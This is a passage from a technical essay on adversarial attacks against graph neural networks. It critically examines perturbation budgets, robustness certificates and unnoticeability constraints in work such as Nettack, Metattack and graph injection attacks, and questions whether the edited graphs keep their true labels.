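The caution is sensible, but it is unclear why it should begin at two edges. Two edges are half of the average paper's edges in Cora and about 70% in Citeseer. Even one edge is a quarter in Cora and about 35% in Citeseer. If the danger is that the attacker removes most of the evidence about a node, the limit should depend on that node's degree, but $m$ is the same for every node in the graph.

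For some tasks, changing a single edge can change the correct answer. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan dataset with an explicit rule that the bank approves an applicant whose income is above 5 and who has more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 and three connections, so she should be rejected, but with one more connection she should be approved. If the new contact is a friend of a friend, the two graphs are equivalent under the small-modifications rule with $b=2$, and a model that correctly switches to approval is counted as failing. Deletions have the same problem, since an applicant with the same income and exactly four connections should be rejected after losing one.

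Zhang and colleagues look for the smallest change that would alter the model's decision, known as a counterfactual explanation. They want to show Alice what she would need to do, not to attack the model. They point out that attacks and counterfactual explanations are both meant to flip a prediction. Whether a flip reveals a defect or a sensible reason depends on the correct answer after the edit, which can't be determined by counting edges.

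### A mistake that was "reasonable"

Dai and colleagues saw this when they drew some of the edits that GradArgmax chose. In one drawing, the attack deletes a neighbour with the same label as the target. The prediction changes even though the target still has other neighbours of its own class. They call the model over-sensitive here, which seems fair.

In another drawing, the edge joins the target to a node of a different class, but that node leads to a large community of nodes from the target's own class, two hops away. The attack presumably removes this edge, which cuts the target off from the community. This time the researchers call the model's mistake "reasonable", because the model had lost good evidence for the right answer.

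The indicator returns 1 in both cases, so both count as successful attacks. The researchers told them apart by looking at the evidence that remained around the target, which the formula doesn't include. They don't report how many of the successful attacks were of the reasonable kind. An exhaustive attack will find such edges wherever they exist, so these attacks could make up a fair share of the total.

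If the paper's topic is the same as before, the model's answer is wrong, even if the mistake is reasonable given how little evidence was available. This problem differs from over-sensitivity because better training might fix a model that overreacts to losing one neighbour among several, but it cannot recover evidence that is no longer in the graph.

### Two reasons to trust the edited graphs

Dai and colleagues have no gold-standard classifier, so they cannot check whether their edited graphs keep the true label. They think the label is highly likely to stay the same because the change is tiny and within two hops, and the node features are unchanged.

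Deleting one of Cora's 5,429 edges is a tiny change to the graph, but not always to the node, as the degrees show. That the deletion is within two hops of the target is even weaker evidence that the true label is unchanged, because a deletion farther away would have practically no effect on a two-layer model. *Indirect Adversarial Attacks via Poisoning Neighbors for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Takahashi, 2020) describes this reach as a weakness, since an attacker may be able to fool a network from up to as many hops away as it has layers. Any deletion that fools the model will therefore be close to the target, whether or not it changes the true label. If anything, closeness is a reason to doubt that the label is unchanged, because a paper's own citations are normally better evidence of its topic than citations between other papers.

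The unchanged features are a much better argument that the true label stays the same, at least for papers. If a paper's true label is the topic of its text, deleting one of its citations from a database cannot change that label. A paper on genetics is still about genetics, and it keeps all 1,433 of its word features.

But this argument conflicts with the warning about two edits. If the text alone fixes the topic, deleting any number of edges cannot change it, and the warning is unnecessary. The warning is justified only if the correct label depends partly on the edges, in which case leaving the features alone does not guarantee that the label stays correct after even one edit. Gosch and colleagues later measured how often a few edits change the label on artificial graphs.

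The features also help less on other tasks. In component counting, they contain no information about the true label. Finance is probably somewhere in between. Whether a transaction is abnormal may well depend on which buyer, seller and card it connects, so deleting an edge could remove what made it abnormal.

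## Perturbation budgets per node, per graph and by degree

In the small-modifications rule, the edit limit is the same for every target and covers only edges. Zügner and colleagues let the limit grow with the target's degree, and they count changes to node features as well. Their attack, Nettack, has to stay within a budget $\Delta$:

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i}\big|X_{ui}-\tilde X_{ui}\big|+\sum_{u<v}\big|A_{uv}-\tilde A_{uv}\big|\le\Delta$$

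Here $X$ and $A$ are the original feature and adjacency matrices, and the tildes mark the edited versions. The first sum counts changed feature entries and the second counts changed edges. Each edge appears twice in the adjacency matrix, so the condition $u<v$ ensures that it counts only once. With $\Delta=5$, an attacker could add two citations, delete one and change two words.

The budget counts changing one word the same as changing one citation, which is odd for a paper with three links and 1,433 word features. When Zügner and colleagues tested each kind of change separately, edge changes shifted the scores of their stand-in model more than feature changes did. Combining them worked best and took only about three changes to flip a prediction.

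### Which nodes the attacker may touch

Nettack also limits where the edits can be. The attacker controls a set of nodes $\mathcal A$, and every edit has to involve one of them:

$$\tilde X_{ui}\neq X_{ui}\Rightarrow u\in\mathcal A,\qquad \tilde A_{uv}\neq A_{uv}\Rightarrow u\in\mathcal A\ \text{or}\ v\in\mathcal A$$

The set $\mathcal A$ contains only the target node in a direct attack and excludes the target in an influencer attack. The attacker can change an edge if at least one of its ends is in $\mathcal A$, so in a social network, someone who controls a single account can link it to any other account.

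Suppose the target is P in the five-paper graph with edges P–Q, P–R, Q–R, R–S and S–T. A direct attacker can change the four pairs that contain P, as well as P's words. An influencer who controls R can change the four pairs that contain R, including P–R. Zügner and colleagues say the target of an influencer attack is not directly manipulated, but under their formula the influencer can cut its own link to the target.

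### Degree plus two

For their main experiments, Zügner and colleagues set $\Delta=d+2$, where $d$ is the target's degree, because they had observed that high-degree nodes are harder to attack.

Nettack chooses its edits using a simplified GCN without the nonlinear activation $\sigma$. It calculates how much each permitted edit would raise the score of the highest-scoring wrong class relative to that of the original class, makes the most damaging edit, and repeats this until the budget runs out. Each edit must also pass statistical tests meant to keep it unnoticed. The researchers then retrain an ordinary GCN on the edited graph and check its prediction for the target node.

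Each data split had 40 target nodes: the ten that the model classified correctly with the largest margin, the ten with the smallest margin, and 20 chosen at random. The table gives the share of targets that the retrained GCN classified correctly. Cora-ML is a dataset related to Cora, with 2,810 papers and 7,981 edges, and PolBlogs is a network of political blogs.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
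|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Random edges to nodes of other classes | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nettack through five neighbours | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Nettack on the target itself | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The direct attack on Cora-ML lowers the share of target nodes classified correctly from 0.90 to 0.01. The attack also works against models that Nettack did not use to choose its edits. For DeepWalk, which learns from random walks and ignores node features, the share falls from 0.82 to 0.02.

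These figures show severe damage, but the attacker's budget is very generous. For example, a classifier might give each node the most common class among its neighbours and keep the node's old class if there is a tie. If a target has $d$ neighbours, all of its own class, each deletion removes a vote for that class and each addition can supply a vote for another. An attacker can therefore flip the prediction with $d+1$ edits, so a budget of $d+2$ is enough for any $d$.

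After such an attack, the target has more neighbours from the new class than from its original class. If the true label depends on the neighbours at all, the new prediction may well be correct. Gosch and colleagues tested how often edits of this size change the true label.

### Global and local budgets

Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, set separate limits on how much of the whole graph may change and how much may change at any one node, which Nettack combines in one budget. They first divide the possible edges into groups. Fixed edges, $E_f$, are always present. Fragile edges, $F$, are those the attacker may include or leave out, whether or not the original graph has them. Any other pair of nodes stays unconnected.

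The perturbation set then contains every graph whose edge set $\tilde E$ consists of $E_f$ and some selection from $F$, provided that

$$|\tilde E\setminus E|+|E\setminus\tilde E|\le B\qquad\text{and}\qquad |\tilde E^v\setminus E^v|+|E^v\setminus\tilde E^v|\le b_v\ \text{ for every node } v$$

$B$ is the global budget and $b_v$ is the local budget of node $v$, whose own edges are $E^v$. If the fragile edges are exactly the existing ones, the attacker can only delete edges, as in Dai and colleagues' experiment on citation graphs. If all existing edges are fixed and the missing ones are fragile, the attacker can only add edges. Fragile edges can also represent uncertainty without an attacker, such as links that a database may have recorded wrongly.

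Bojchevski and Günnemann work with directed graphs and count an edge only towards the budget of the node where it starts. In a citation graph, $b_v$ would therefore limit changes to a paper's reference list, but not the number of other papers that start citing it.

In an undirected graph, it is natural to count an edit towards both endpoints of the edge. On five nodes, a global budget of two edits allows 56 graphs, including the original. Adding a local budget of one edit per node reduces this to 26, because the two edits can no longer share a node. It also prevents the attacker from isolating P, which would require deleting both of its edges.

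A global budget is often a percentage of the graph's edges. The Cora citation graph lists 5,429 links, or 5,278 distinct edges after removing duplicates, so a 5% budget allows 263 edits. Without a local budget, an attacker could make all 263 at one node. The paper with the most edges could lose all 168 and gain 95 new ones, and a paper with the median three edges could lose them all and gain 260. With a local budget of one edit per node, 263 edits would have to involve 526 different papers.

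The next table shows what each rule allows at a single target, as a share of the edges that the target had originally.

| Rule | Degree 1 | Degree 3 | Degree 20 | Degree 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edit | 100% | 33% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Degree plus two | 300% | 167% | 110% | 101% |
| 263 edits, no local budget | 26,300% | 8,767% | 1,315% | 157% |

A local budget would have to be a fraction of each node's degree to protect low-degree nodes as well as hubs. But an attacker can only add or remove whole edges, so a 10% limit would allow no edits to nodes with degree below 10.

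### A budget for damaging the whole graph

*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) uses a global budget because its attack, Metattack, has no single target. Metattack edits the graph before training so that the trained model misclassifies as many nodes as possible.

An edited graph is admissible if at most $\Delta$ edges differ from the original (at most $2\Delta$ entries of the adjacency matrix), no node has lost all its edges, and the degree distribution passes the same statistical test as in Nettack. There is no per-node budget, so the attacker can delete all of a node's original edges if it adds a new one first.

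Metattack tunes the graph much as a researcher would tune a learning rate. It trains a simple model for 100 steps and calculates how a small change to each entry of the adjacency matrix would affect the loss after training. It then makes the most damaging permitted edit and repeats the process.

An attack that changed 5% of the edges in Cora-ML (399 edges) raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 24.5%. A baseline that deletes random edges within classes and adds random edges between classes raised it only to 18.0%, even though it used every true label. On Citeseer, the attacked GCN did worse than a model that doesn't use the edges.

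The increase of eight percentage points is hard to compare with Nettack's larger effects because the two attacks apply their budgets differently. Metattack produces one edited graph for all nodes, while Nettack starts again from the original graph for each target. If all 2,810 nodes in Cora-ML used their budgets of degree plus two on the same graph, they would make 21,582 edits, or 2.7 times the number of edges in the graph.

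Zügner and Günnemann trained a GCN on the original Cora-ML graph, then tested it on a version in which Metattack had changed 25% of the edges. Accuracy fell only from 85% to 83%. The attack does its damage by corrupting training, and the edited graph still contains enough evidence to classify most nodes correctly. This is a better reason than the size of the budget to think that the true labels are unchanged and the failures are real errors, although it doesn't settle the matter for any particular node.

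### The fewest edits that change a prediction

A fixed budget can be too small to flip one node and wastefully large for another. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, therefore reverse the problem and look for the smallest edit that works:

$$\rho_c=\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad p_y(\delta)-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(\delta)<0$$

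The vector $\delta$ has one entry for each node that the target $c$ could connect to, and a 1 means the attacker adds or deletes the edge between $c$ and that node. $\|\delta\|_0$ is the number of 1s, and $p_k(\delta)$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$ after the edits. The result, $\rho_c$, is the robustness of the node, which is $d+1$ for the neighbour-vote classifier above.

MiBTack searches for the most damaging edits within the current budget, temporarily allowing edges of any strength between 0 and 1. It then lowers the budget if these edits fool the model and raises it if they don't. It repeats these two steps, crossing back and forth over the point where the prediction flips, to close in on a small set of edits that fools the model.

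MiBTack gives more information than a success rate because we can compare the number of edits it finds for each node with the node's degree. If one edit flips the prediction for a node with 20 edges, the classifier has probably failed, but this is much less clear if the prediction flips only after a node loses all three of its edges. However, the search can miss smaller attacks. If it finds one with three edits, the true minimum may still be one or two, and ruling that out requires a proof.

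### What a robustness certificate proves

A robustness certificate is a proof that no graph in the perturbation set changes the model's prediction. If $s_k(\tilde G,c)$ is the model's score for class $k$ at the target node, the certificate has to establish that

$$\min_{\tilde G\in\mathcal B(G,c)}\ \min_{k\neq y}\big(s_y(\tilde G,c)-s_k(\tilde G,c)\big)>0$$

This means that class $y$ scores higher than every other class on every allowed graph. A failed attack is much weaker evidence of robustness, because a better attack might succeed.

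With $|F|$ fragile edges, there are $2^{|F|}$ possible graphs, which is usually too many to check individually. Bojchevski and Günnemann avoid this by choosing a type of model that first scores each node from its features alone, then averages the scores of all nodes, weighted by how often a random walk from the target visits them. The walk keeps returning to the target, so nearby nodes usually count most. The worst graph can then be found by choosing the edges that make the walk visit nodes with misleading scores more often.

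With only local budgets, an algorithm can improve the choice of edges at every node in parallel until no change helps, and it provably reaches the worst case. One run per pair of classes covers all target nodes, so Cora's seven classes need at most 49 runs. The result is exact, so every node gets either a certificate or an edited graph that changes its prediction. With a global budget, all nodes share a limited number of edits, and the problem becomes NP-hard. Bojchevski and Günnemann then compute a lower bound on the worst margin, which still proves robustness if it is positive but is inconclusive if it is negative.

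These budgets don't depend on the true labels of the edited graphs. In the loan example, the bank should reject Alice when she has three connections and approve her when she has four. A certificate that one added connection cannot change her rejection would prove that the model wrongly rejects her with four, so a perfect model could not obtain it.

The class $y$ in the formula can be the model's prediction instead of the true label. The certificate then guarantees that the prediction stays the same throughout the set, even if it is wrong.

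A certificate for a larger budget, such as ten edits instead of one, is harder to obtain and sounds more impressive, but its perturbation set is also more likely to contain graphs on which the model should change its answer.

### One edit in the 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues published a benchmark in May 2026 for which they used 354,501 of 453,461 training runs to choose good settings for the models, a step that earlier studies often skipped. The table gives the share of targets misclassified on Cora when the graph is edited once after the model has been trained. GNNGuard is a defence that reduces or removes the influence of edges between dissimilar nodes.

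| Attack | GCN | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 13.20% | 6.27% |
| SGA | 26.27% | 8.40% |
| FGA | 27.87% | 6.67% |
| GOttack | 28.53% | 8.40% |
| PGD | 29.33% | 6.80% |
| Nettack | 29.60% | 6.80% |
| PR-BCD | 32.13% | 8.13% |

The baseline picks edges from node degrees and features without using any model. Against GNNGuard, the best published attacks beat this baseline by only about two percentage points. With retraining after the edit, the highest rates were 33.47% for the GCN and 10.27% for GNNGuard. Larger budgets gradually weakened the defence, and the share of misclassified targets, averaged over three citation graphs, rose from 5.46% with one edit to 17.61% with five.

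GNNGuard helps against these attacks, but the attackers did not know it was in use. Ngo and colleagues left out attacks designed to get around a particular defence, so an informed attacker might do better than 6–8%.

An attack success rate can also be low because the model ignores edges. On Chameleon, a graph of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages often belong to different classes, GNNGuard removed every edge, so no attack fooled it with any budget from one to five edits. Such a model would also wrongly keep its prediction after an edit that changed the true label.

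An attack's success at a given budget also depends on how well it searches for edits. With one edit per target on Squirrel, another Wikipedia graph, PR-BCD fooled the GCN on 69.87% of targets, while Nettack fooled it on only 1.87%. Since the budget was the same, Nettack's low figure reflects a poor search. Squirrel has 5,201 nodes, so a direct attacker with one edit has 5,200 edges to choose from, which is few enough to try them all.

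### How the choice of targets changes the result

Most studies choose 40 target nodes the way Nettack did, but Ngo and colleagues also select some by degree. With a budget of one edit per target, this selection method lowered the success rates of Nettack, FGA, PGD and PR-BCD against a GCN by 7 to 12 percentage points on Cora. On PubMed, the success rates of Nettack, FGA and PGD fell by 22 to 24 points.

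High-degree nodes account for much of the difference. In the benchmark, attacks caused only 5% to 28% of them to be misclassified, even without a defence. Attacks that changed features succeeded on 94.85% of low-degree nodes and 11.92% of high-degree nodes.

Zügner and colleagues got a very different result with their degree-plus-two budget. After their attack, the model correctly classified 0.3% of targets with one to five edges and 5% of those with at least 100, so high-degree nodes were hardly safer. The two studies do not really conflict, because whether hubs count as robust depends on whether the budget grows with degree. Five edits are a tiny share of a hub's edges, but the degree-plus-two budget allows 102 edits to a node with 100 edges, which is enough to replace them all.

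Neither set of targets is a random sample, so the 32.13% for PR-BCD is not an estimate of how many Cora papers one edit could flip. In Dai and colleagues' exhaustive search over 1,000 test papers, deleting one nearby edge flipped 12.7% of the correct predictions. Their attacker could not add edges, which probably explains part of the gap, but a fifth of the benchmark's targets are also nodes that the model classified correctly by only a small margin.

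### Spreading a feature budget by degree

Degree plays another role in Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, an analysis from October 2026. They give the attacker one total budget for changing features anywhere in the graph and ask how to divide it among the nodes. The changes can be of any size, and their squares may add up to at most $\gamma$. For a GCN without the function $\sigma$, the attack that moves the model's outputs most changes node $u$ by

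$$\|\Delta X_u\|=\sqrt{\gamma}\,\sqrt{\frac{d_u+1}{\sum_v(d_v+1)}}$$

where $d_u$ is the node's degree and the 1 accounts for the link from each node to itself. The size of the change grows with the square root of $d_u+1$. All nodes change in the same direction in feature space, which depends only on the model's weights.

In the five-paper graph, the values of $d_u+1$ are 3, 3, 4, 3 and 2, which add up to 15, so paper R gets 4/15 of the squared budget and paper T gets 2/15. In Cora, a hub with 168 links would get a change 6.5 times as large as the median paper's.

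The square root comes from the averaging step. Multiplying by $\hat A$ leaves a pattern proportional to $\sqrt{d_u+1}$ unchanged, and no other pattern grows, so a change with this shape passes through any number of layers without fading. The formula describes how an attacker should distribute a global budget across nodes, and is not a local budget like degree plus two. Hubs get more of the global budget because the pattern is larger at high-degree nodes, but this doesn't imply that their own predictions are easier to flip.

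When the attacker has a single target, each node's best share of the budget depends on how strongly its features affect the target, and in a two-layer network nodes more than two hops away get nothing. Mafi and colleagues used this rule to build an attack that flips whole word features, and tested it on 40 correctly classified Cora papers. Changing one word of the target paper fooled a GCN in 13.0% of cases and changing five words did so in 23.0%, compared with 8.0% and 19.5% for Nettack.

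Ngo and colleagues report much higher rates for feature versions of five attacks, between 27% and 31% on Cora with a budget of one. The studies chose their targets and tuned their models differently, but the gap is too large for us to use either study to determine how many word changes are equivalent to one edge change.

Feature edits also weaken the best argument that the true label is unchanged, which was that the paper's text stays the same, though changing one word out of 1,433 will rarely alter a paper's topic. The formula for the whole graph changes every paper by a fraction of a word. Cora records only whether a word is present, so the resulting feature matrix does not describe any possible set of papers.

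## Constraints meant to keep edits unnoticed

A budget limits how much an attacker can change, but a graph edited within that budget can still look nothing like real data. Zügner and colleagues thought this was most likely when an attack needs a large budget to succeed. They therefore added two unnoticeability constraints to Nettack. One requires the edited graph to preserve a statistic of the original's node degrees, and the other requires it to preserve a statistic of which words occur together.

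### A test for changed degrees

In many real networks the share of nodes with degree $x$ falls roughly as $x^{-\alpha}$, a pattern known as a power law. Zügner and colleagues estimate the exponent from the $n$ nodes whose degree is at least some minimum $d_{\min}$:

$$\alpha\approx 1+n\Big[\sum_{i}\log\frac{d_i}{m}\Big]^{-1},\qquad m=d_{\min}-\tfrac12$$

The log-likelihood measures how well a fitted power law explains a list of degrees:

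$$\ell=n\log\frac{\alpha-1}{m}-\alpha\sum_i\log\frac{d_i}{m}$$

(This is the standard form. The formula in the Nettack paper differs slightly and has a plus before the sum of log degrees, where a power law needs a minus.)

The test fits one power law to the original graph, one to the edited graph, and one to both lists of degrees pooled together. It then compares the separate fits with the pooled one:

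$$\Lambda=2\,\ell(G)+2\,\ell(\tilde G)-2\,\ell(\text{pooled})$$

$\Lambda$ is close to 0 if a single power law fits both lists as well as two separate ones do. Nettack accepts an edit only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004, and it repeats the test after every edit, always comparing against the original graph.

Zügner and colleagues set the threshold using a p-value of 0.95 instead of the usual 0.05, arguing that someone looking for manipulation would worry more about missing it than about false alarms. For large samples from the same power law, $\Lambda$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. With a cutoff of 0.05, the test would flag two samples as different when $\Lambda$ is above 3.84, which happens for one in 20 pairs from the same power law. The 0.95 cutoff makes the threshold nearly a thousand times lower, so the test flags 95% of such pairs.

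The test is less strict than it sounds, because the 95% applies to two samples drawn independently. An edited graph is a copy of the original with a few degrees changed, so $\Lambda$ starts at 0 and grows slowly. If $n$ stays the same, $\Lambda$ is roughly $n\delta^2/2$, where $\delta$ is the relative change in the sum of $\log(d_i/m)$. For the 2,810 papers of Cora-ML, with $d_{\min}=1$, this sum is at least 1,948, and edits pass if they change it by less than about 0.17%, a limit of at least 3.3. If Nettack attacks a paper with three links and spends its whole budget linking it to five other papers with three links each, the sum rises by about 2.4, so the attack passes.

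The test is much harder to pass on a tiny graph, but it does not always stop the worst edits. In the five-paper graph, adding the edge P–T gives $\Lambda\approx0.058$, which fails. Deleting S–T gives about 0.0003, which passes, even though the deletion leaves T with no edges. With degree 0, T drops out of the sample, and the average over the remaining nodes barely changes. Metattack's rule against isolating nodes would have blocked this edit.

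The test also uses only two numbers from each graph, the count of nodes with degree at least $d_{\min}$ and the sum of their log degrees. If a node of degree 2 and a node of degree 8 both end up with degree 4, neither number changes, because $2\times8=4\times4$.

### A test for added words

A similar test on how often each word occurs would miss unusual combinations, because an edit can put two words together that never appeared in the same paper while hardly changing the overall word counts. Zügner and colleagues therefore build a co-occurrence graph, in which the nodes are words and an edge joins two words if some paper in the original data contains both.

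To decide whether word $i$ may be added to paper $u$, imagine a random walker who starts at one of the paper's original words and takes one step to a word that has occurred with it. The attacker may add $i$ if the walker is likely enough to land on it:

$$\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{k_j}\;>\;\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{1}{k_j}$$

$S_u$ is the set of the paper's original words, $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ have occurred together, and $k_j$ is the number of words that have occurred with $j$. The right-hand side is half the highest probability any word could reach.

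Suppose a paper contains "genome", "protein" and "method", which have occurred with 50, 100 and 1,000 other words. Their weights $1/k_j$ are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.001, which add up to 0.031. A new word can be added only if the weights of the words it has occurred with add up to more than half of that, or 0.0155. A word that has occurred only with "genome" passes with 0.02, while one that has occurred with both "protein" and "method" fails with 0.011. Common words like "method" have little weight because they occur with so many other words.

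Deleting a word is always allowed, since it creates no new combination of words. An attacker with a large enough budget could therefore delete every word that reveals a paper's topic.

### What the constraints changed in the experiments

Zügner and colleagues ran Nettack with and without the constraints. Without them, the degree distribution drifted further from the original with every edit. The attack still succeeded under the constraints, so they made the edits more realistic while weakening the attack only slightly.

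The constraint affects which words the attack changes. Without it, the attack often changed "david" in papers on neural networks and "chemical" in papers on probabilistic models, though neither word occurred in any of the original papers in the respective class. With the constraint, the words it changed most in neural-network papers included "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference", each of which already occurred in at least 25 papers in that class.

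Those words are less conspicuous, but they are typical of another class, probabilistic models. Adding several of them gives a reader who sees only the list of words some reason to change their mind about the topic, while adding "David" does not. So the constraint may have pushed the attacker towards words that are stronger evidence about the true label.

Zügner and Günnemann report that the degree test did not significantly limit the damage from Metattack either. On Cora-ML, 71.4% of Metattack's edits added an edge between papers of different classes, and 15.3% deleted an edge between papers of the same class. About 87% of the edits therefore made the links less informative about a paper's topic, and all of these edits passed the degree test.

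### A swap that leaves every degree the same

Replacing two edges, a–b and c–d, with a–d and c–b leaves every degree unchanged, because each of the four nodes loses one edge and gains one. $\Lambda$ is therefore exactly 0, and an attacker can repeat the swap until the budget runs out. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use this swap in *AHSG* to argue that the degree test cannot protect the meaning of a graph.

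In the five-paper graph, suppose P, Q and R are about genetics and S and T are about ecology. The attacker replaces the edges P–Q and S–T with P–T and S–Q. Three of the five edges now cross topics, up from one, and S and T no longer have any neighbour from ecology. If the links are part of what makes a paper an ecology paper, the true labels of S and T may have changed.

Nettack tests the graph after every edit, so the attacker must also pass the test at each of the four intermediate steps. This is easy in a graph with thousands of nodes, because one edge barely affects the test statistic.

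An attacker who controls only P can't do the full swap but may not need to. Replacing edge P–Q with P–T lowers Q's degree from 2 to 1 and raises T's from 1 to 2. Q and T exchange degrees, so the list of degrees is unchanged, and the test does not depend on which node has which degree.

### Is the degree constraint worth having?

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, leave the degree constraint out of their attacks and use only a limit on the number of changed edges. They have three objections:

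1. The degree distribution is one arbitrary property among many that could distinguish two graphs.
2. It describes the whole graph, and its relationship to the class of any single node is opaque.
3. Enforcing it has a negligible influence on how well attacks work, as Metattack showed.

They conclude that the constraint amounts to an additional weak defence.

*DeepInsight* (2021) provides good evidence for the first objection. It found that Nettack and Metattack tend to link the target to low-degree nodes and to increase the number of neighbours it shares with other nodes. Somebody who checks those attributes could notice an attack that passes the degree test. The swap supports the second objection because it can replace a node's neighbours with nodes of another class without changing the degree distribution.

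A statistic can help catch attackers even if it doesn't reveal a node's class. If an attack distorts the degrees badly enough for a routine check to catch it, the operator can remove the edges, and a high measured success rate means little. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) make a similar argument for a different statistic in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, where they point out that database administrators can easily detect and remove edits that disrupt it.

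I think the reply works as a point about security, but it depends on what the operator knows about the original graph. Computing $\Lambda$ requires the original graph's degrees, so an operator with no data from before the attack can't use the test. An operator who has the whole original graph doesn't need it, because they can list the changed edges directly. The test suits the cases in between, such as a graph that grows every day and whose past degree distribution is on record.

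The third objection is also weaker than it looks. If the constraint barely hinders an attacker, researchers lose little by including it, and it still rules out the clumsiest attacks. But they can't cite it as evidence that the true labels are unchanged.

### Homophily constraints for injected nodes

In many systems, an attacker can't edit other people's links but can open new accounts. A graph injection attack adds new nodes, with features the attacker chooses, and connects them to existing ones. This freedom makes the attack powerful. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a GCN without the function $\sigma$, the best injection attack does at least as much damage as the best attack on existing edges and features with an equal or smaller budget.

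It also makes the attack conspicuous, because the most damaging features are usually very unlike those of the target. Linked nodes normally resemble each other, a tendency called homophily. Chen and colleagues measure it by comparing a node's features with a weighted sum of its neighbours' features:

$$h_u=\cos(r_u,X_u),\qquad r_u=\sum_{j\in N(u)}\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j\,d_u}}$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, and $N(u)$ is the set of $u$'s neighbours. The formula does not use labels, which an attacker may not have. An attack is homophily-unnoticeable if it changes the distribution of $h_u$ over all nodes by no more than a set amount.

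Rejecting edits one at a time, as Nettack does, would not work here, because an ordinary injection attack breaks the constraint with practically every edge it adds. Chen and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from the attacker's objective, so the search minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}-\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{|V_{\text{atk}}|}\sum_{u\in V_{\text{atk}}}h_u$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ is low when the attack does well, $V_{\text{atk}}$ is the set of injected nodes and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. They call this the harmonious adversarial objective, or HAO.

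The penalty makes a large difference against defences that drop edges between dissimilar nodes, such as GNNGuard. The table gives the accuracy on Cora of the best such defence, which is 85.7% accurate without an attack.

| Injection attack | Without HAO | With HAO |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.1% | 52.6% |
| TDGIA | 83.4% | 57.0% |
| ATDGIA | 83.1% | 42.2% |

With HAO, all three attacks bring even the best of these defences below 61.8%, the accuracy of a model that ignores the edges. However, HAO makes the attacks somewhat weaker against models with no defence.

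Without the penalty, the defences looked nearly perfect because the attacks were so easy to filter out. But high homophily doesn't show that the true label is unchanged. In the loan example, Alice should be approved once she has a fourth connection, so if the attacker injects a very similar applicant and links the two, homophily stays high but the correct answer changes.

*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) nevertheless uses homophily to check whether edits preserve a graph's meaning. It reports no significant shift towards lower homophily on two datasets of news-sharing graphs, with budgets of 5% and 25%. For some models, the larger budget raised homophily. This is reassuring about detection, but a statistic that can improve as the attacker makes more changes is a poor measure of how much meaning remains.

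### Sampling degrees for new nodes

Injected nodes can also stand out because of their degrees. *GANI* (Fang, Wen and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier attacks usually gave every new node the average degree, which added many nodes with identical degrees at once. GANI instead copies the degree of a randomly chosen existing node for each new node, up to twice the average, so degrees that are common in the graph are also common among the new nodes.

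GANI assigns each new node a class at random and gives it the features that occur most often in that class. A genetic algorithm then chooses the neighbours that cause the most misclassifications. If two choices are equally damaging, it selects the one that lowers homophily more, measured here as the share of neighbours with the same label. GANI preserves the degree distribution but deliberately lowers homophily, which HAO preserves. Fang and colleagues point out that HAO, in turn, may distort the degrees.

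With 5% new nodes, the GANI attack lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 83.6% to 77.3%. The researchers ran DOMINANT, a program that looks for unusual nodes, and none of the injected nodes were among those it ranked most unusual. They conclude that the injection is unnoticeable enough.

Their own results give some reason for caution. The AUC is the chance that the detector rates a random injected node as more suspicious than a random original one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On PubMed it was 0.20, so the injected nodes usually looked more normal than the original ones, and an operator who knew this could reverse the ranking and get 0.80. Injected nodes with the same assigned class also have identical features. On Cora, about 124 injected papers share only seven different lists of words, which a search for duplicates would probably find.

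### Constraints on learned representations

Two more recent attacks replace hand-picked statistics with vectors that a neural network has learned. AHSG, the attack by Yuan and colleagues, starts from a trained two-layer GCN and takes each node's vector after the first layer. It assumes that this vector is the sum of two parts:

$$h=d\,P+e\,T$$

All nodes of a class share $P$, which carries the "primary semantics", the information that decides the class, while $T$ differs from node to node. A weighted average of vectors from the same class therefore keeps $P$ and mixes the $T$ parts. AHSG looks for averages that make the second layer misclassify nodes, with a penalty for moving too far from the original vectors. It then searches for edge changes within the budget that make the first layer output vectors close to those averages.

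With 10% of the edges changed, AHSG lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 82.3% to 64.6%, compared with 67.3% for the next best attack. To check whether the attack preserved the graph's meaning, Yuan and colleagues ran it on artificial graphs, for which a reference classifier can compute each node's most likely class from the process that generated the graph. This classifier labeled 92.4% of nodes correctly before the attack. After AHSG, 90.3% of nodes kept their correct label, compared with 77% to 83% after the other attacks.

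*JANUS* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) injects nodes under two constraints. A new node's features have to be close to those of real nodes near the target, as measured by optimal transport, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. As printed, the formula lets all the weight go to a single real node, so it reduces to the squared distance to the nearest one, and an exact copy would score 0. To constrain the structure, a second network learns to distinguish real subgraphs from edited ones, and the attacker learns to produce edited subgraphs that this network classifies as real.

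JANUS raised a GCN's error rate on Cora from 19.1% to 60.7% with one new node and one edge. On a graph of products, an outlier detector got an AUC of 0.48 against JANUS, about the same as guessing. It got 0.90 against an attack with HAO, so preserving homophily did not hide those nodes from a detector that measures something other than homophily. Zhang and colleagues test whether anyone would notice the new nodes, but not whether the true labels stay the same.

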